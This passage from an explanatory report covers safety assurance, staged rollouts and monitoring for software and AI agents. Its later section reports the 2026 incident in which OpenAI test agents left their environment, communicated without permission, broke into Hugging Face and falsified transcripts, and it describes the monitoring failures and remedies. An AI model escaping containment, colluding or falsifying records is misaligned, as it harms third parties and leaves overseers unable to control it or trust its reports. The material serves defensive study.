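3. They revise each prior using the test results and report the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the program fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and it has passed 1,000 tests. The worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest failure rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but failures are hardest to detect. A program with the lower failure rate passes all 1,000 tests with a probability of 0.905, and one with the higher rate does so with a probability of 0.368. The assessor's confidence in the claim is therefore at least

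(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 0.957

The failure-free formula needs about 3,000 tests for 95% confidence, so much of the confidence here comes from the assessor's initial belief. If the assessor had initially been only 50% sure, the same tests would have given 71% confidence. The result is conservative about everything the assessor did not specify, but it can't correct a stated belief that is wrong.

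*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a driverless car that has operated in winter and is about to operate in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in either season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor holds the second belief because 14% of winter scenarios are difficult, compared with 9% of summer scenarios. The claim is that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios.

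Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 from 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. They estimate that those 1,000 old scenarios replace about 120 new ones. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the calculation used for the single program above gives 0.827 without winter evidence, rather than 0.844, and the paper omits its proof.

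The winter results count only because the assessor believes that summer is no worse. Weather records can support that belief, but for a retrained model the best support would usually be tests of the new version, which the assessor was hoping to avoid. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed and left updates to future work, though Salako and Zhao describe an earlier use of the same idea for a system that replaces an older one. The belief also becomes harder to justify as updates accumulate. If each of ten updates independently has a 90% chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that none of them made the program worse is about 35%.

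### Arguments that change with the software

Test results are usually only part of the case for a system's safety. An assurance case, also called a safety case, sets out the argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and links each claim to its evidence. For a heating system, the main claim might rest on three others: that the controls are safe, that the monitor is safe, and that a fault in one can't affect the other. Engineers might support these with simulations, tests and a formal proof. If somebody updates the monitor, the engineers can see which claims they have to support again.

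Self-adaptive software, which monitors itself and its surroundings and adjusts its own settings or parts, can change too often for engineers to revise the safety argument by hand. In *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) proposed that people and the software together keep producing evidence for as long as the system operates. Engineers establish before release whatever won't depend on later conditions, and the system adds the rest as it runs.

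Weyns and colleagues list ten requirements for keeping safety evidence valid as software changes. The strictest is probably that the safety argument must be updated before the system does anything the previous version of the argument didn't cover. There must also be evidence that the tools producing the safety evidence can be trusted, and people must be able to audit the result. It takes less work to verify a range of safe behaviour before release and then check only that each change stays within it.

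*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a working version called ENTRUST. Before release, engineers make mathematical models of the system and the controller that will adjust it. They verify the controller and write an assurance case with gaps for facts they can't yet know. While the system runs, the controller measures those facts, calculates which settings meet the requirements, switches to the best ones and fills the gaps with the results. It repeats this after every reconfiguration and saves each version of the assurance case for auditors.

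They tried ENTRUST on two systems:

| | Underwater survey vehicle | Currency-trading system |
|---|---|---|
| What can change | Speed, and which of three sensors are on (147 combinations) | The supplier of each of six services (64 combinations) |
| Verified before release | The controller can't get stuck, and the vehicle stops if no suitable settings turn up within 2 seconds | The controller can't get stuck, and the system places no order if no suitable settings turn up within 2 seconds |
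| Verified while running | At least 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres | At least 90% of runs succeed, with a response within 5 seconds |
| Time for the running check | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

At one point, a sensor on the vehicle slowed from four measurements a second to one. With its old settings, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements every 10 metres. The controller compared all 147 combinations of settings, switched from the slow sensor to another and raised the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres a second. It then completed the assurance case for the new settings.

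The vehicle was simulated and the trading system was a prototype on one computer, so neither ran in a real ocean or market. Calinescu and colleagues also assumed that the requirements and the underlying system were correct. Checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system, which limited their version to hundreds of combinations, fewer than the 1,024 that ten optional tools produce.

### Large AI models

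ENTRUST can verify new settings in seconds because a small mathematical model describes how the sensors behave. Nobody has a comparable model of what a large language model will do with any request it might receive, so a controller can't calculate whether the next version is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which offers templates for safety cases, lists further obstacles to keeping them up to date. Live systems produce too much evidence to process, revising a safety case automatically is computationally hard, and the field has no common standards for doing so.

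The statistical methods don't need a model of how the software works, but most of them need answers that someone can mark as right or wrong. ZayxShawn tested only small models on arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. Balachandran's guarantee doesn't cover open-ended text that a judge has to rate, such as a letter to a supplier. An agent's changes can also alter the tasks it faces, which *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) identifies as a basic difficulty in judging self-modification. For example, a purchasing agent that changes suppliers will receive different invoices from the ones in its tests.

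Companies can get round some of these problems by giving the model fewer choices. Sun and colleagues proved that if an agent must choose from a fixed list of procedures, each carried out by ordinary code, testers can put an upper limit on how often it fails without knowing which procedure it will choose. Suppose the purchasing agent has three approved ways of matching an invoice to an order. The testers check an imaginary agent that pays whenever any of the three would pay. The real agent can't make wrongful payments more often than this one, whichever procedure its model picks. The supplier can then replace the model without repeating these tests, provided the three procedures stay the same.

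This is stricter than checking the procedures one by one. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, two statistical tests for approving a drug each had an error rate of about 5%, but using the second whenever the first failed to approve the drug raised the rate to 5.9%. The result covers only wrongful payments, so the company would have to test separately for the possibility that a new model could pay too few invoices.

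An assurance case for an AI model can become outdated even if the model never changes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats the case as something developers must keep revising, partly because users discover new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Evidence about an unchanged model therefore needs an expiry date too.

None of these methods can keep up with 1,000 agents that each write their own notes, but the company can still have lasting evidence about limits that the agents can't change. If its bank enforces the $200 daily limit on each agent, tests of that limit remain valid when the supplier releases version 4.4, because the update doesn't change the bank's software.

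## Limiting access and releasing in stages

Besides the bank's spending limit, companies can set other limits that an agent can't change, which reduce the damage from a failure even if nobody predicted it. They can restrict what one instance can reach and how many instances change at the same time.

### Permissions the model can't change

Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, giving a program only the access its task requires. For an agent, this restriction belongs in the interface between the model and its tools. Nannini and colleagues point out that a language model can disregard an instruction like "do not delete files". An attacker may also override the instruction by hiding others in an email the agent reads. An agent that summarises someone's email should get a connection that can read messages and has no command for sending or deleting them.

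The interface also has to check who is asking. Suppose a company's agent can read the payroll and a junior employee can't. If the employee asks the agent what the director earns, the interface should apply the employee's access rights instead of the agent's.

Many agents hold standing passwords for email, customer records and payments, so an attacker who takes over the agent gets access to all of them. Nannini and colleagues recommend issuing a separate credential for each action, just before the agent performs it. To pay an invoice, for example, a purchasing agent would request permission from a separate program. That program would compare the invoice with the order and issue a credential that is valid for five minutes and only for a $140 payment to one supplier. If a fraudulent email then caused the agent to try to pay someone else, the bank would refuse the payment.

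This doesn't help if a fake invoice passes the comparison, because the agent then does harm with a permission it properly holds. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents which found that current defences don't prevent this kind of harm.

Some permissions are much more dangerous together. Spain's data protection authority, using an idea from the programmer Simon Willison, advises that an agent without human oversight shouldn't combine untrusted input, sensitive data and independent actions that affect people. A purchasing agent that reads suppliers' emails, sees bank details and pays invoices combines all three. The company could split it into two agents, so that one reads the emails and fills in a form with only an amount and a supplier code, and the other pays from the form without seeing the emails.

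These restrictions make agents less useful. The email agent can't send the reply its user wanted, and every credential request takes time. The paying agent can't read a supplier's explanation for a higher price, so a person has to handle it. Companies can reduce these problems by starting with narrow permissions, logging the requests the interface blocks, and adding access where legitimate work is being blocked.

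### Partitions and mixed versions

A partition is a boundary that stops a failure in one group of instances from reaching another. The company with 1,000 purchasing agents might divide them into 20 groups of 50, each with its own memory, credentials and bank account. Suppose a fraudster gets an agent to store a note with false bank details for a supplier. If all 1,000 agents share one memory, they could lose $200,000 a day. With partitions, only the 50 agents in that group can read the note, and they can lose at most $10,000 a day.

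The boundaries between groups also block useful information. If a supplier really does change banks, 20 groups have to find out separately. Money left over in one account also can't cover a shortage in another.

Partitions don't contain a fault that every copy already has. A company can limit such faults by running different versions, or different suppliers' products, in different groups. But each version needs its own tests, and separate versions may still fail together because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Old versions also lack recent security fixes. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and Australia's cybersecurity centre, warns customers who deliberately stay a release or two behind. Attackers can study a fix to find the hole it closes, then attack machines that haven't been updated. Keeping old versions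 for a few days during a release makes more sense than keeping them for months.

### How large a trial has to be

In a staged release, a company applies a change to a small share of machines first and widens the release only if no fault appears. Engineers often call the first group the canary.

Suppose an update has a fault that causes 1 in 10,000 machines to fail each day. If failures are independent, a one-day trial on n machines misses the fault with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

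| Machines in a one-day trial | Chance of missing the fault | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 10 |

The largest trial almost always finds the fault, but it does so by breaking about 10 machines. Running the trials in order of size does less damage. If the company tries the update on 1,000 machines on the first day, 10,000 on the second and 100,000 on the third, and stops after any day with a failure, the expected number of broken machines is

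0.1 + (0.905 × 1) + (0.333 × 10) = 4.3

The release has a 0.905 chance of reaching the second day and a 0.333 chance of reaching the third. If the company instead sent the update to 10 million machines at once, about 1,000 would fail on the first day.

A company can also use fewer machines for longer. A thousand machines running for 30 days have a 95% chance of revealing the fault if the daily risk stays the same. Thirty days is too long for an urgent security fix, and CISA advises manufacturers to consider different speeds for urgent and routine changes.

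These figures assume that someone can tell which failures the update caused. If 1 machine in 1,000 crashes on an ordinary day, a one-day trial on 100,000 machines would produce about 100 crashes even without the update, give or take 10, so 10 more caused by the update would be easy to overlook. The extra crashes would stand out clearly only with about a million machines, and by then the update would have broken 100 of them. Crash reports that identify the faulty component largely solve this problem.

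### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, so a serious fault in Falcon can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends Falcon small files that describe new kinds of attack.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent one of these files to its customers' Windows machines without a staged release. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Withdrawing the file protected computers that came online later but did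 little for those that kept crashing before they could download the corrected version.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when a new version of Falcon introduced a type of file with 21 fields but supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed because the test files had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The first few files sent to customers had the same wildcard and worked. The July file was the first to require a particular value in field 21, so Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because it was built on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values.

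Months of successful releases had therefore provided no evidence about field 21. A small trial would have revealed the fault quickly, because it struck as soon as Windows sent Falcon a certain common type of notification. A hundred computers would probably have been enough. If CrowdStrike had started with one in every thousand of the machines that crashed, it would have broken about 8,500 of them.

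CrowdStrike classed the file as configuration data instead of code. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that such files did not go through the same tests and reviews as software updates. Sending them quickly is useful because customers have less protection against a new attack until the file arrives. But even a one-hour trial would have prevented most of the damage.

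The company made several changes afterwards:

- Its tools now check that the number of fields matches the number of values, and Falcon checks that a value exists before reading it.
- It tests every new file, and its tests put specific values in every field.
- New files go to a canary group and then to successively larger groups. CrowdStrike waits and collects data at each step, and reverses the release if it finds a problem.
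- Customers can choose where and when these files arrive.
- It hired two outside security companies to review the code.

The new field checks mainly prevent a repeat of the same mistake. Staging is more valuable because it also limits the damage from mistakes nobody anticipated. Customer control lets a hospital try each file on a few spare computers first, though its other machines then wait longer for protection.

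### Faults that staging misses

Some faults take longer to appear than the trial lasts. If an update slowly fills a machine's memory and crashes it on the tenth day, a one-day trial won't reveal the crash even on a million machines, and only a longer trial will.

Some faults appear only after a trigger, such as a date. Google had this problem in 2025 with Service Control, the system that checks requests to its cloud services. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), engineers released new code region by region from 29 May, but the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change. That change came on 12 June, and services failed around the world. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) calls this "staging land mines across regions". The new code also lacked a feature flag, a switch that would have let engineers turn it on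 gradually. Testers can catch some of these faults by triggering every new part of the code during the trial.

Attackers can choose when to trigger a fault. Someone who discovers a security hole in the canary version has good reason to wait until the other machines have it too. A trial without incidents is therefore almost no evidence of security, and a company also needs testers who try to break in.

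The last kind of fault appears only when many instances run at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were dark. The cars treat these as four-way stops, but sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and some delayed cars added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam might require moving particular cars first.

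A small trial of driverless cars couldn't have shown that a power cut would overwhelm the support team. Suppose the team can answer 40 requests a minute and each car asks for help once every ten minutes during a power cut. A hundred cars make 10 requests a minute, which the team can handle. A thousand cars make 100, and the backlog grows by 60 every minute. Simulating the full fleet before expanding would reveal the problem, but only if the simulation included a power cut.

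### Confidence bootstrapping

Companies usually choose the size of each stage by judgement. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, showed how to calculate it for driverless cars. Proving that a car meets a lifetime safety target takes hundreds of millions of miles. Their method instead calculates how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit, and each stage completed safely justifies a larger one.

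The method uses conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the driving software will never cause an accident, and assumes nothing about how bad it is otherwise. One car then drives safely for a month. For a claim about another three car-months, the worst case is a faulty car with a 61% chance of getting through each month. The assessor's confidence that the next three car-months will be safe is at least

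(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61⁴) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.61) = 0.90

With 80% initial confidence and a 10% limit on the risk of an accident, the fleet can therefore go on to do three times as much driving as it has already done. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, one car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If those 13 car-months pass safely, the nine cars can drive for another 39 car-months, or about 4.3 months each.

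Nobody could be 80% sure that a complex car relying on machine learning has no dangerous faults. For early trials, Bishop and colleagues instead use 80% confidence that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, an accident rate that low adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk of an accident over the first 100 car-months. The approximation suits a pilot but not mass sales, because the added risk grows with the total distance driven.

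A growing fleet also uses up its safety margin faster. If a safe driving record justifies five times as much driving in future, one safe year justifies five more for a fleet of fixed size. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time, and one safe year justifies only about 1.45 more (√6 − 1).

Safe Autonomy's *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) objects that relying on accident-free testing exposes the public to undue risk, and that phased releases of updates have the same problem. It proposes basing expansion on the strength of the safety case instead. The calculation partly supports this objection. For an assessor who starts only about 1% sure that the software is faultless, a safe month would justify little more than one extra day at the same 10% limit. Most of the confidence has to come from simulations, closed-track tests and design reviews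 before the first public trip. Bootstrapping is best used to limit how fast a fleet with a good safety case may grow.

The records from each stage also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. For example, a safety monitor that fails to brake has usually made a much worse error than one that brakes for no reason. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that logs which count failures without recording their type can make unreliable software look safe, even when assessors try to be cautious.

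The method assumes that the software stays the same, and a single accident destroys the confidence built up so far. Suppose the company starts with 10 purchasing agents and each month runs three times as many agent-months as it has completed in total. It could run 30 agents in the second month, 120 in the third and 480 in the fourth, and would pass 1,000 in the fifth. If the supplier replaced the model every month, the company would have to start again each time unless it could show that the new model was no worse than the old one.

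### When partitions share the same parts

Partitions fail when the groups share a dependency. Google's Service Control had a separate data store in each region, but Google copied policy data between them almost instantly, according to the incident report reproduced by Ventrata, a Google customer. The regional boundaries therefore did not stop the bad data from spreading.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had two global outages in late 2025. A faulty data file triggered one and a configuration setting was involved in the other. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* also reports that the company's engineers use its own security products to reach its systems, so a network failure could lock out the people who had to repair it.

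A company should first list what its partitions share, including the model, the login system, configuration files and support staff. It should then calculate the worst case for each shared part as if the partitions didn't exist. The 20 groups of purchasing agents all use one supplier's model, so a fault in the model could still cost $200,000 a day.

Settings and data also need staged releases. Cloudflare now packages most configuration changes, releases them gradually, and automatically reverses them if the network's health gets worse. For some services, it starts with non-paying customers, so they do some of the testing for paying customers. A company running agents should treat changes to the agents' instructions, tool lists and shared notes the same way.

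Engineers must also decide what each group does when a shared part stops working. Cloudflare's systems now keep the last working configuration where they can. If none is available, some let traffic through without the usual check, because a website with weaker filtering is better than one that is offline. A purchasing agent that can't check an invoice should instead stop paying.

Engineers need a way to repair a failed system that doesn't depend on that system. Cloudflare built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. The company believes its changes would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, but the changes haven't been tested against a different fault of the same size.

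Separating everything would cost too much, and some functions need shared data. Google copies policy data worldwide to enforce a customer's usage limit across every region. It could give each region a fixed part of the limit, but a customer might then run out in one region with plenty left in another. A company may also have only one supplier whose model is good enough for the job. If a company can't split or duplicate a shared part, it has to run fewer agents or lower their limits until it could withstand all of them failing together.

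## Monitoring in operation and reporting incidents

A company that has capped its agents' possible losses still has to detect losses as they happen. The earlier worst case of $1 million for the 1,000 purchasing agents assumed that nobody noticed the losses for five days. If someone notices and stops the agents on the first day, the loss is at most $200,000.

To monitor software, a company has to decide what to measure and what to compare it with. It also has to decide who receives the alarm and what that person may do about it, because even an accurate alarm is useless if the recipient can't act on it.

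Harm is often a poor measure because it comes to light late. A supplier may not mention a double payment for months. Companies therefore also track earlier signs of trouble, such as the share of orders that go to new suppliers. These signs are less certain, since a rise in that share may mean that the agents are malfunctioning or only that an old supplier has closed.

### An alarm for slow drift

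The simplest alarm goes off when a measurement passes a limit. Suppose about 5% of the agents' orders normally go to suppliers they have never used before, and the company sets the limit at 10%. If the share rises to 8% and stays there, the alarm never goes off, although something has probably changed.

A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small excesses over time. The British statistician E. S. Page devised it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps a running total, S(t):

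S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − slack)

Here x(t) is the measurement on day t, the baseline is its normal value, and the slack is the daily excess that the company is willing to ignore. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good days can't hide a later problem. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

The table shows nine days with a baseline of 5, a slack of 1 and a threshold of 7.

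| Day | Orders to new suppliers (%) | Share minus baseline and slack | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | +2 | 5 |
| 8 | 7 | +1 | 6 |
| 9 | 8 | +2 | 8: alarm |

The alarm goes off on day 9, though the share never exceeded 8%. A lasting rise of 2 points adds about 1 to the total each day, so the company would usually learn of it in about a week. Detecting a rise of 5 points would take two days. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but slower warnings, and a rise smaller than the slack can go unnoticed for a long time.

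### Baselines that move

Normal behaviour changes as a business grows, so companies often recalculate the baseline, for instance as the average of the previous 30 days. Recalculating it can completely hide slow drift.

Suppose the share of orders going to new suppliers rises from 5% by 0.05 percentage points a day. The baseline, a 30-day average, rises too and lags by at most 0.78 points. This is less than the slack, so the running total stays at zero. After a year, 23% of orders go to new suppliers and the alarm has never gone off. If the baseline had been fixed at 5%, the alarm would have gone off on day 37.

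An alarm that uses only a recent baseline can miss slow changes. The same problem occurs in bio-creep, where each update looks acceptable compared with the one before. The company can run two alarms, one with a recent baseline to catch sudden changes and one with the baseline from the original assessment to catch slow ones. The second alarm will also go off for harmless changes, such as a new product line that needs new suppliers. Somebody then has to approve a new baseline and record why, and this approval should be as strict as the approval for a change to the tests.

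### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose the 1,000 agents take a million actions a day between them, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. Even this low error rate produces about 1,000 false alerts a day. At two minutes each, checking them takes 33 hours, a day's work for about four reviewers. If ten actions a day are harmful and the monitor catches all of them, only about 1% of the alerts are genuine. Reviewers who have dismissed hundreds of false alerts are likely to dismiss a real one.

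Each additional monitor increases the chance of a false alarm. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a test for unfair treatment that compares each of five groups of customers with everyone else. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Lowering the chance for each comparison to 1% keeps the overall chance below 5%, but the company then needs stronger evidence before it acts.

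These calculations also assume that one observation doesn't affect the next, but the same customers come back, and attackers tend to strike in bursts. Marín and Chaudhary offer a correction that counts correlated observations as fewer independent ones. If the correlation between neighbouring results is 0.5, for example, 300 results count as 100.

A company can reduce the work by combining alerts that have the same cause and by matching the response to how much harm a mistake would do. Software can hold a suspicious payment for an hour without asking anyone, because a delay does little harm. A person should get a phone call at night only for the few alerts that might justify suspending a whole group of agents.

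### Harm that exists only in the sum

Monitoring each agent separately can miss a fault they all share. Suppose 1,000 agents each place ten orders a day and get 1% of them wrong, and an update doubles the error rate. Each agent now makes a mistake about every five days instead of every ten, a change that could take months to notice. The daily total rises from about 100 errors to about 200. If errors are independent, chance usually moves that total by only about 10 either way, so anyone who adds up the errors across all agents will notice the increase on the first day.

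A single bad agent can also go unnoticed in the total. If one agent starts making ten errors a day, the total rises from 100 to about 110, which looks like ordinary variation. The company therefore needs to track errors both in total and for each agent.

Monitoring also has to group transactions in the right way before adding them up. Suppose a fraudster gets each of a company's 1,000 agents to buy a $24 item from the same fake supplier. The company loses $24,000, but no agent comes near its $200 limit. The fraud becomes obvious when someone totals the orders by supplier. Other faults might show up only in totals by model version, delivery address or hour, and nobody can list every useful grouping in advance.

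When the agents belong to different companies, none of those companies can calculate the total loss. A bank could see many customers paying the same account, and a model's supplier could see the same error across its customers. A regulator could find the pattern only if companies reported their small losses, and few would think a $24 loss worth reporting.

### Estimating risk while an agent runs

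Marín and Chaudhary, who published their proposal in April 2026, start from the observation that an agent can become unsafe without ever exceeding its permissions. Their system, RiskGate, is meant to allow an action only if

S ≥ U + SB + RG + ε

S estimates how well the action fits the agent's normal behaviour, and ε is a safety margin. The other three terms estimate risks that are invisible in a single action:

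- U is drift. RiskGate compares the recent mix of tool calls and outcomes with a reference mix.
- SB is bias. It compares how often the system blocks one group of people with how often it blocks everyone else.
- RG is the "reality gap", the difference between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence.

In practice, RiskGate combines drift, bias and the stability of its own settings into a score from −1 to +1, and checks sequences separately with yes-or-no rules. It also fits a straight line to the last 50 scores to estimate when the score will reach zero. Its automatic interventions can tighten a limit but never loosen one, so an attacker can't use them to relax the controls. If no limit can be tightened further, RiskGate stops the agent.

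Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured how many failures RiskGate catches, how quickly it catches them, or how many false alarms it produces. They work through two invented cases with assumed numbers. In one, an attacker tries to make five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just under the $5,000 limit at which a second person must approve. After four transfers, the drift measure is at about 2% of its alarm level and the overall score is still healthy. The sequence rule blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has gone. The rule looks for at least three small transfers that together reach the approval limit, so the third transfer already met its stated conditions.

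In the other case, an agent decides on 500 loan applications and gradually refuses more applicants from a minority group. Their refusal rate rises from 12% to 38%, while everyone else's stays at 12%. RiskGate intervenes at application 300, when the gap is about 16 points. An ordinary statistical test would not detect the gap until about application 408, and without intervention the gap would pass the 25-point limit at about application 481. The early warning is valuable, but a gap that size at application 300 could still be chance (p = 0.15), so acting on such gaps will produce more false alarms.

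The loan case also shows a weakness in the overall score. At application 300, the fitted line predicts failure after another 1,219 applications, but the fairness limit is only 181 away. The healthy parts of the score hide the failing one. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative, but overestimating the time left is the more dangerous error. They also recommend watching each limit separately, which catches the problem here. The way RiskGate chooses thresholds is similarly inconsistent. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed failures, yet the part that learns the thresholds penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed failure.

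They also assessed on paper how well RiskGate covers eleven failures that other researchers had documented in AI agents. They rated its coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The low rating was for collaboration between agents, because RiskGate monitors each agent separately.

In November, Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, proposed a related system that would estimate how much of the monitored system's risk comes from its data, its hardware and its model, then adjust whichever part seems responsible. They accept that behaviour alone may not reveal the true cause. Their proofs depend on stated assumptions, and the basic version leaves out human oversight and interactions between AI systems, both of which were central to the most serious monitoring failure of 2026.

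### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In mid-2026, OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in these tests left their test environment, coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI confirmed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

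Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
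| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident and found that agents had compromised an internal service | Engineers repaired the service, and tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
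| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | It informed Hugging Face and went public the next day |

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before disclosing it, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The worst of the break-in happened between July 11 and 13, so OpenAI took about a week to learn what its agents had done.

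OpenAI had useful warnings before the attack. On June 27, staff even identified the right test. On July 5, they treated the damaged service as a security problem but did not recognise that agents that should have been isolated were working together. The people who had seen the signs in May, the people on call in June and the leaders in July each had part of the information. Nobody was responsible for putting the warnings together, so more alarms of the same kind would not have solved the problem.

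OpenAI also did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. These monitors read the text in which a model reasons before acting. OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since some agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they would detect a different kind of misbehaviour.

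Future monitors may also have less reliable records. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a strong reason to keep logs where agents can't alter them.

METR's investigation was limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on July 7 to 13. To read the transcripts, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine OpenAI's response and remedies or check OpenAI's report. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends on OpenAI's report alone, though a company has little reason to invent such failures. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it gave the agents.

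### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI stopped using the model that drove most of the attack and placed its weights in restricted storage. It is isolating risky tests more strictly, with several independent barriers between an agent and the internet. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring when models use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This requirement applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

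The most important change is in how OpenAI responds to alarms. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also setting out who may stop a test and who may restart it, and is working on ways to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

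The pause rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If OpenAI had classed the June 27 alert as severe, staff would have had to pause the test unless they could show that nothing was wrong. The rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, and it will be effective only if severe alerts are rare. If staff received ten false ones every night, they would soon start looking for quick reasons to dismiss them.

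Thirty minutes seems short enough for an incident like this one. METR found that more than 50 agents had joined the unauthorised communication within a few hours of its start, and the break-in came days later. But thirty minutes would be too long for an agent that can empty an account in seconds, and a spending limit is more useful than any alarm in that case.

OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI could easily have monitored how many agents were stuck on these unsolved tasks, although it could see the connection clearly only afterwards.

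### Duties to report

A company that discovers an incident may prefer to keep quiet about it. Reporting laws take away that choice for certain events.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written plan for monitoring it after sale, and to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026. California's SB 53, which covers the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026.

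| | AI Act, Article 73 | Cyber Resilience Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | Developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | A vulnerability that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
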